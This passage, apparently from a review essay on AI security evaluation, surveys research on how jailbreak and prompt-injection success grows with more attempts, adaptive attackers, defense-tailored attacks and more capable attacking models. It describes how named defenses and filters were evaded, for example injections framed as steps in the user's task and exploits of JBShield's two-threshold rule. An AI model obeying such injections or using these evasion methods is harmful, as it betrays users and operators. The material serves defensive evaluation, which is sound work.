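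More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Over 1,000 attempts, it would report a success for about 63% of the requests the model never answered. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged reply themselves. But a false alarm could still stop the search early, and they think this is why the curves for some models appeared to level off.

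For most models, the results followed a simple formula:

−ln(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

Here, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. The team used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were too low for the models that were easiest to break. The formula describes the curves but doesn't explain why *b* has the value it does.

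### Two models with the same 1%

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on differences between requests. A model may answer one harmful request fairly often and another almost never. The paper's method, SABER, estimates how these chances vary across requests and uses that estimate to predict the effect of repeated attempts.

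Let θ be the chance that one attempt succeeds on a particular request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is (1 − θ)^N. ASR@N is then 1 minus the average of (1 − θ)^N over all requests.

To take that average, SABER assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of θ, which is also ASR@1, is α/(α + β). A small α means that many requests have a chance very close to zero.

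Multiplying this density by (1 − θ)^N just raises the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The result has the same shape as before, with β + N in place of β, so the average is a ratio of two of the constants:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the last ratio is close to N^(−α), which gives

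ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

α controls how fast the unbroken share shrinks. Making ten times as many attempts divides that share by about 10^α, which is 10 if α is 1 but only 1.26 if α is 0.1. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means the risk grows quickly, but under their formula it means the risk grows slowly.

Now take two invented models that both have an ASR@1 of 1%. Model A has α = 1 and β = 99, and Model B has α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. The exact formula gives these results:

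| Attempts per request | ASR, Model A | ASR, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

(The shorter formula works only when N is much larger than β. For Model A at 100 attempts it gives 1% instead of 50%.)

Models A and B both have a 1% single-attempt success rate, but the successes are spread differently across requests. In Model A, nearly every request has a small chance of success, typically around 0.7%, so a thousand attempts break most of them. In Model B, about one request in 40 succeeds more than 10% of the time, while over half succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. The easiest 6% of requests account for nearly two-thirds of Model B's 1%. Once those have succeeded, the attacker is left mostly with requests that hardly ever work.

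An evaluator has to try the same requests repeatedly to tell the two models apart. Testing more requests once each would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 *HarmBench* requests in 12 settings, combining three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. One attack, Best-of-N, made random changes to the text. The other two used language models trained to add text to the request (ADV-LLM) or rewrite it (Jailbreak-R1). In each setting, the team ran 10,000 attempts per request to find the true ASR@1000, then tried to predict it from a random 100 of those attempts.

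A simple method is to take the observed success rate for each request as its true chance. This goes wrong for hard requests, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a chance of zero and stays unbroken forever in the forecast. SABER instead fits α and β to all the requests together, so it allows for small chances that 100 attempts would probably miss. The version that worked best starts from the measured ASR at n attempts and extrapolates to N:

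ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

For example, if the attack has succeeded on 70% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, the remaining 30% shrinks to about 9.5% after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast success rate is about 90.5%.

SABER's mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. With the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by the *HarmBench* judge, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. SABER predicted 89.4% and the simple method 77.2%. SABER underestimated the success rate more often than it overestimated it, so its forecasts tended to make the model look safer than it was.

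The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM did better than random text changes on the first attempt, but the text changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM fell behind because it worked well on some requests from the start but made slow progress on the rest, which is reflected in its lower fitted α (0.16, compared with 0.37 for the text changes). A developer who used ASR@1 to choose which attack to defend against would have picked the one that is less dangerous when attackers persist.

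The Beta distribution fit reasonably well, passing the team's statistical tests in nine of the 12 settings. But it assumes every request has some chance of succeeding, so its forecasts always reach 100% eventually. If a filter always blocks some requests, the true curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case, but finite testing can't easily distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one.

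All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as N only if they differ, which requires randomness in the attack, the model or the defense. Sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives the same reply counts as one attempt.

SABER also assumes that the attack stays the same. Its α and β describe one attack on one model, with one judge and one set of requests. Hughes and colleagues changed the attack by combining Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the many-shot prompt alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

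### When an added prompt changes the shape of the curve

Adding adversarial text can do more than speed up the same curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled replies from Llama and OLMo models with and without such text in the prompt. (They call this prompt injection, but the attacker here is the user, so it is a jailbreak.) They describe the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts with two formulas:

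- Without adversarial text, or with text too weak to matter much, it is about C · k^(−ν).
- With strong adversarial text, it is about C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

C, ν and μ are constants fitted to the data. The first formula is polynomial and has the same form as SABER's, with ν in place of α. The second adds an exponential factor, which eventually shrinks faster than any power of k. The shift from one to the other is the polynomial–exponential crossover.

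Without adversarial text, the share of requests that remain unbroken falls slowly because some requests have a success chance so close to zero that they need more attempts than the attacker has made, however many that is. Strong adversarial text raises the chance for every request, including the hardest. If every request has at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, the probability that a given request remains unbroken after k attempts is at most 0.99^k, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

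Suppose, as an invented example, that C is 1 and ν is 0.5, and that μ is 0.01 with adversarial text. After ten attempts, 32% of requests are unbroken without the text and 29% with it, a difference that a small test could easily miss. The figures fall to 10% and 3.7% after 100 attempts, and to 3.2% and about 0.0001% after 1,000. Someone who fitted the polynomial formula to the first ten attempts with adversarial text would predict that about 2.4% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, when almost none would. Applying the exponential formula to plain requests would instead predict too few unbroken requests.

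Whether the curve keeps its polynomial form depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. In tests by Halder and colleagues, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B departed from the polynomial under attack, while the curve for a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. SABER's errors were also small for the two attacks that use a trained attacking model, so adversarial text doesn't always make the polynomial forecast inaccurate.

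In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) suggests that the exponential part of the curve may come from the size of the benchmark. If every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, the chance that the request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaging over many requests of different difficulty produces the slower decline, but a benchmark contains only a few hundred. Once the attacker has broken nearly all of them, the hardest one dominates the average, and the curve turns exponential. When Biroli took smaller random subsets of 400 requests, the curve turned exponential earlier, which is consistent with this explanation.

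Biroli's main experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, so they don't directly test the adversarial text that Halder and colleagues used. Both accounts could be partly right, since text that makes every request easier would also exhaust a benchmark sooner. But they differ on requests outside the benchmark. If the bend comes from the number of requests in the benchmark, a harmful request that isn't in it may be far harder to break than the curve suggests.

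Biroli also found that the exponent isn't constant even before the bend. On one small Qwen model it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. When he fitted SABER's Beta distribution to 100 attempts on two Qwen models and extrapolated to 10,000, the forecasts of the unbroken share were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, compared with 1.2 for his own more detailed formula. Extrapolating a hundredfold is therefore much riskier than the tenfold step Feng and colleagues tested.

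### When the attacker learns between attempts

Best-of-N does not use the information in a refusal. A more careful attacker reads the reply and changes approach, so the attempts are no longer independent.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a benchmark for this kind of attacker. In each of its 21 scenarios, a target model does a job, such as summarizing a meeting or making the final decision on a research paper, and the attacker controls part of the text the target reads. A program checks whether the target has broken a rule, for instance by accepting a paper that should have been rejected. The attacker is another language model, which receives its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the program's feedback. The target starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

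Three models took turns as attacker and target, with five contests for each pairing and scenario, or 945 in all. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
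| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

(An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which the full paper revised.)

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look nearly perfect. After 15 rounds, the attack success rate against Gemini was about twice the rate against Claude, and the overall rate was still rising when the contests ended. The small gap between Claude and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

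Claude and Gemini also had opposite weaknesses that these averages don't show. In a scenario where the model had to protect another user's password, attackers beat Claude in 9 of 15 contests and each of the other two models once. When the attacker faked new review scores for a paper, Gemini lost 8 of 15 contests and the others lost none. The pattern held in larger follow-up tests.

To separate the effect of learning from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers the same 15 attempts on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none. The scenarios were few, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be luck. SABER's formula doesn't apply to an attacker who learns, because the chance of success changes between attempts. Fitting it to attempts made without history could badly underestimate the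 risk.

An Opus attacker on three scenarios also succeeded less often against targets that remembered the earlier rounds (31.5%) than against targets that started afresh each time (57.4%). A model that has just refused several suspicious requests seems more likely to refuse the next one. The attacker can avoid this by opening a new session for every attempt, unless the system carries information from one session to another.

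What the attacker learns is also partly specific to the target. The team saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them unchanged. These inputs worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had beaten and in 11.8% against the other two. As with any static attack, a low success rate for these inputs would be weak evidence that a model could withstand a new search.

### How the budget changes a comparison of sizes

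The number of attempts can also change how much model size seems to matter. Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, used a search in which a language model writes an invented conversation to precede the harmful request. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 5, and the search builds on the conversations that scored best. The team allowed up to 100 attempts for each of 50 *HarmBench* requests. These are the shares that reached a score of at least 4, which means a nearly complete harmful answer:

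| Target model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |

With ten attempts, GPT-OSS-120B looks 36 points safer than GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. With 100 attempts, the gap is 10 points. The larger size seems to have delayed the attacker, much as it did in the invented example with two levels of compute. But the result also depends on the threshold for success. If only a score of 5 counts as success, the gap is 20 points at ten attempts, 32 at 50 and 18 at 100.

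Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that large budgets are often inefficient because most gains come early. That holds for the weaker models, but GPT-OSS-120B showed no sign of levelling off. Its share of requests with a score of 5 rose from 28% at 10 attempts to 46% at 50 and 72% at 100, a gain of 18 points over 40 attempts and then 26 over the next 50. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge, so it graded its own replies, and its mistakes could have affected both the search and the scores.

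The team also suggests that limiting the number of attempts can protect stronger models, and the 40% at ten attempts supports this. But a limit works only if the provider can tell which attempts come from the same attacker, and it misses attempts made on a different model. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, so no provider can count the attempts made on it. The team took 40 of the most harmful attacks it had found against that model and sent them unchanged to commercial models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 and 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7.

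## What happens when the attack is built for the defense?

Most published defenses fail when an attacker designs the attack around them. The attack success rate (ASR) often rises from near zero to above 90%, and a few dozen attempts per case can be enough. The fullest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of 12 defenses mentioned at the beginning, which Nasr and colleagues later presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference.

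### Old attacks and borrowed optimizers

Nasr and colleagues object to two common ways of testing language-model defenses. Many teams replay jailbreaks or prompt injections from earlier papers. Designers often build their defenses around such examples, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defense handles the attacks it was made for. Other teams run an optimizer from an earlier paper, such as GCG (a gradient-based search for attack text), without changing it or giving it much compute.

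GCG is a poor substitute for PGD, the attack that made image classifiers relatively easy to test. In its original form, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a 20-token string, and people working by hand still often find attacks it misses. If a defense survives a short GCG run, the most likely explanation may be that GCG didn't work very well.

Running an optimizer on the defended model doesn't make an attack adaptive. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) count GCG as a fixed attack even when it has the target's weights, because its method doesn't depend on how the defense works.

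### One loop, four attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of the same attack loop. In each, the attacker proposes some inputs, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses those to update how it makes new ones.

The gradient version was ordinary GCG. The team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable and used this one on a single defense.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model without safety training. It sends an input, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions per case, a training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring inputs more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper that proposed the defense.

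The search version is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a pool of past attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes new ones after reading a sample of them with their results. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of success or failure alone wouldn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless try. Each case had a limit of 800 queries.

To test the defenses against human attackers, the team ran an online contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants could watch the target's reasoning and actions and adapt to what they saw, but nobody told them whether a defense was active. They had less information than the automated attackers.

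For each defense, the team chose the attack methods it thought most likely to work. It also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an optimizer may exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of breaking the defense. In one test, the attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed little about the defense.

### Why each kind of defense failed

Three of the 12 defenses add text to the prompt. To keep the model focused on what the user wants, Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 95% of the time or more on three of the four models tested. Many successful injections presented the attacker's action as a step needed to complete the user's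 task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help. The third defense, RPO, adds a passage optimized against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time and GCG 96%.

Three others train the model on known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore injected instructions. Circuit Breakers, aimed at jailbreaks, changes the model's internal processing to divert harmful content before it reaches the output. The search attack raised MetaSecAlign's attack success rate to 96%, from a reported 2% on a static benchmark. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every test against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Andriushchenko and colleagues had listed Circuit Breakers among the promising directions for defense.

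These models had learned to resist the attacks in their training data, but the attackers used different ones, often imitating system-level instructions. Training on too narrow a set of attacks can even make a model worse. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a case in which developers added automatically generated attacks to the training data, but these clustered around two templates, and the attack success rate of a different family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The adversarial training that held up for image classifiers generated new attacks against the current model throughout training. These three defenses did not do this to the same extent.

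Four of the defenses are filters, separate classifiers that try to recognize an attack and block it. When the filters guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, which a filter can't block without also blocking a lot of harmless text. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four, already had this problem. Turning it on cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

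The last two defenses rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system treats the text as an attack. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that passed this check and still redirected the main model. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attack worked by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

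MELON, the other hidden check, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text. The search attack reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B without being given any information about the second run, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When it was given the full design, it reached 95% by making the injected instruction depend on which task the agent was doing.

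An attacker may not need much skill to get that knowledge. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes giving a defense's code to AI coding assistants. The assistants worked out the defense's hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote attacks tailored to them. These attacks raised ASR by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense, DRIFT.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of prompt injection defenses partly to a shared weakness. Existing defenses recognize particular patterns of attack, when they should assess whether each embedded instruction is relevant to the user's request. This explanation fits the filters and the trained models well. It fits MELON less well, because MELON does test whether an action depends on the user's request, and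 it failed because the attacker could tell the test from the real task.

### What the 12 results can support

The headline figures hide large differences between the models behind the defenses. Seven of the defenses are add-ons that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated messages, files and bookings. They used 80 of its scenarios. These are the ASRs for two of the four models:

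| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
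| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Anyone who tested a defense on this model with the static attack would have measured a 0% attack success rate and might have credited the defense. On Gemini, the static attack was enough to show that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did very little.

The 1% mentioned above similarly comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the model's static ASR was 5%. The search attack raised the ASR with Spotlighting from 1% to 99%.

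The adaptive results are also less uniform than the summary suggests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses make a model no more robust, but Spotlighting cut the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That difference of about 22 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance. The team expects that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini most of the time. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they report that the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Several parallel searches might do better than one long one.

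Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defenses by these numbers. They followed each defense's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, goals and attack methods differ. They deliberately gave the attackers large budgets, which may or may not be the right standard for a deployed product. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore doesn't show that every defense fails.

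### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contest and the search attack for 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of an automated search. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. It is fairer to conclude that one good attacker and one automated search did about equally well, and that many people with different ideas did much better than either.

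Variety probably explains much of the crowd's success. An automated search tends to keep using whatever has worked. In an example from Damianakis and Psounis, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could have used that technique too but evidently didn't use it enough. In another comparison they cite, a search that refined its best attacks had a higher ASR than one that explored new kinds (45.5% against 40.0%), but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 81.

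The contest also shows that a broken defense can still make attacks succeed less often. On one task, 11.1% of the attacks that people submitted against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. People still got through, but they needed far more attempts per success. Spotlighting didn't help on its task for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 28.8% of attacks succeeded without the defense and 43.7% succeeded with it. Each comparison covers a single task, and the people who attempted the two versions may have differed in skill.

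Models have improved since that contest. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a later public contest, GraySwan Arena, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The paper takes this as a sign that human red-teamers may be running out of successful attacks. But this was a static test, using attacks transferred from the arena. It shows that old human attacks now rarely work on these models, and is much weaker evidence of what the same people could do if they started again on the new models.

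Kurakin and colleagues then attacked with a group of AI agents that shared notes and compared their best attempts. The agents found injections that worked, including against models that had done well on the arena's attacks. The goals were mostly harmless, such as calling a tool unrelated to the user's task, so a success shows that the model followed the attacker's instructions, but not that it would have done something dangerous.

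### How much does the adaptation itself add?

An adaptive attack usually differs from a static one in two ways: it has been optimized, and this was done with the defense in mind. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates these two differences for a couple of defenses.

The study tested eight defenses on 100 prompt-injection cases, half aimed at a directly harmful action and half at stealing data. One agent used Vicuna-7B and the other used Llama 3 8B. The Llama agent was tested with only six of the defenses because the other two didn't suit its format. The attacker had white-box access to both the agent and the defense. With no defense and no optimization, the injections succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent. The defenses mostly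 lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. But when the attacker optimized the injections against each defense, they succeeded more than half the time in every case.

For defenses that try to detect attacks, Zhan and colleagues gave GCG a second goal. It searched for a string that minimizes

L = w · L_attack + (1 − w) · L_detect

Here L_attack is low when the agent is likely to take the attacker's action, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and w sets the balance between them. A detector built from a small classifier caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

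The comparison that isolates adaptation covers two defenses designed to stop optimized strings. One rejects text that looks unnatural, and the other paraphrases incoming text to break up any carefully tuned wording. The "ordinary" strings in this table come from GCG aimed at an undefended agent:

| Defense and agent | Ordinary optimized string | String adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural-text filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
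| Unnatural-text filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Optimization explains some of the attacks' success, but tailoring them to the defense added 26 to 52 percentage points. An evaluator who ran standard GCG against the paraphrasing defense with the Llama agent would have reported an 8% success rate, slightly below the 9% for plain injections with no defense.

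The tested models are small and old, and few real attackers have white-box access to both a company's agent and its detector. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, so a combination might be harder to beat. Their attack could also be improved. It optimizes only the agent's first action, but stealing data takes two actions, and the attack succeeded less often at data theft than at direct harm.

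### A defense that had passed an adaptive test

JBShield's designers tested it against a version of GCG modified to target the defense and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a different adaptive attack for the same model and reached 53.4%.

JBShield looks inside the model while it processes a prompt. It computes one score for how strongly the internal state resembles that of a harmful request, called the toxic score, and another for how strongly it resembles that of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if

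toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂

where T₁ and T₂ are thresholds set in advance. Because both conditions must hold, an attacker who gets either score below its threshold goes undetected.

Derya and Sunar tested several attacks, each with 100 harmful requests. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse produced harmful answers, but JBShield detected nearly all of its prompts, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.1%. Lowering only the jailbreak score was easy and avoided detection, but the model never gave a harmful answer. Lowering only the toxic score gave an ASR of 50.0%. Their final attack, which both lowers the toxic score and weakens refusal, reached 53.4%. It averaged 46.2% over five configurations.

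The combined attack is less of an improvement than those percentages suggest. Derya and Sunar calculate them only over requests for which the search produced a candidate, which was 94 for the attack on the toxic score alone and 88 for the combined attack. Out of the original 100 requests, both attacks succeeded on 47. The rule that both scores must be high seems to be the main weakness, and an attacker could exploit it without the combined attack.

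JBShield also has a second part, which adjusts the model's internal state when it detects one of the two concepts. With this part in use, the ASR was still 30.7%. After the defense was recalibrated with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt, the ASR still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% against the second part.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal state matches the direction associated with refusing, at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. It relies on the model itself to refuse ordinary harmful requests. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts the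 team had built to beat JBShield.

They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the one against JBShield. This is a much better test than most defenses get. RTV should resist such attacks somewhat, because a jailbreak has to push the model's internal state away from refusal, and doing so also makes the fingerprint look unusual.

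The 7% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Derya and Sunar tried five values for the balance between jailbreaking the model and evading RTV, and the smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Attacks written in natural language are a more obvious route. RTV caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the request, even though nobody had adapted those prompts to RTV. JBShield had caught 77%. All the experiments used one model of one size, so they don't show whether the fingerprint would work as well on a larger model.

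### What happens to the size curve

None of these studies set out to measure the effect of model size, but Andriushchenko and colleagues come closest because they attacked Llama-2-Chat at three sizes. They used the same prompt template for every request to push the model to comply. They then added a short string and changed it at random, keeping each change that made the model more likely to begin its response by complying. For harder requests, they started the search from a string that had worked on an easier one. They allowed up to 10,000 steps per search and ran the process separately for each model size.

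| Attack | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks (written by another model) | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| PAIR (written by another model) | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| GCG | 54% | 30% | 38% |
| Template alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with the full search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows come from earlier papers. Their 13B and 70B figures use different requests and a different judge from the 7B figures, so the differences between model sizes in those rows mean little. The last two rows use the same 50 requests and the same judge. The template's row is 0% for all three models, and the other row is 100% for all three. A team that stopped after trying the template would have had results suggesting that Llama-2-Chat is secure at every size.

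The search needed the right starting point as well as a large budget. The clearest example is R2D2, the 7B model that the *HarmBench* team adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it 6% of the time, and the best earlier attack 61%. The template that worked on Llama-2-Chat succeeded 8% of the time on its own and 12% with the full search. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse a particular prompt structure, so they replaced the template with one that shows the model an example of compliance. The new template succeeded 90% of the time without search and 100% with it. In the earlier notation, the first search raised the budget B but hardly changed the ASR. Changing the template changed the threat regime A, which put the attacker on a different surface.

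These results weaken the case for treating the height of a size curve measured with weaker attacks as the level of risk. The true risk may be far higher at every size. Testing more models with the same attack won't reveal this, since the template alone failed on all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat and would have failed again in a repeat test.

These results don't show that size is irrelevant. When an attack succeeds 100% of the time on every model, the success rate doesn't show how much work each model took to break. The same was true of the white-box test by Xiu and colleagues. Andriushchenko and colleagues publish convergence curves for three models of 7B or 8B parameters, so the curves can't settle whether the 70B model was harder to break.

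Nor do they show that weak attacks always put models in the wrong order. Nasr and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo without any added defense, and the static attack ranked them much as the search attack did:

| Model | Static attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |

Four models are too few to establish a rule, and MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B. The comparisons of different attacks in earlier sections also include several reversals. Still, a weak attack can apparently help show which model is harder to break, even though it reveals almost nothing about how often a determined attacker would succeed. Testing whether a size trend still holds would require adapting the attack separately to each model size in a family and recording the effort each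 one took.

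## What happens when the attacker uses a more capable model?

Attacks succeed more often. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. A newer, more capable model can therefore seem safer than its predecessor just because evaluators tested both with the same attacker.

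### Measuring the capability gap

The team tested 29 targets of different families and sizes. They used four attacks, including PAIR, in which one model attacks another with prompts in ordinary language, much as a human red-teamer would. The attacker had up to 25 attempts, so the attack success rate (ASR) here is ASR@25.

Capability here means a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. Attackers with high scores on the social science questions also tended to succeed more often. This may mean that understanding how to persuade helps an attacker, though a correlation can't establish that.

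The capability gap is the difference between the two models' scores, measured in log-odds:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's mistakes and counts as 0.75 on this scale, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 0.20.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts the ASR from the gap:

logit(ASR) = k · gap + b

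The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The ASR stays near zero while the attacker is far less capable than the target, climbs steeply when the two are close in capability, and flattens out near 100% when the attacker is far more capable. The slope k determines how steep the climb is, and b determines the ASR when the two are equally capable.

The median fit has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so an attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests against an equally capable target. If the attacker's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly double relative to the target's, the odds of a successful attack rise by a factor of 2^1.73, or about 3.3. The attacker needs benchmark odds about 1.6 times the target's to succeed on 50% of requests.

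### One attacker, three generations of targets

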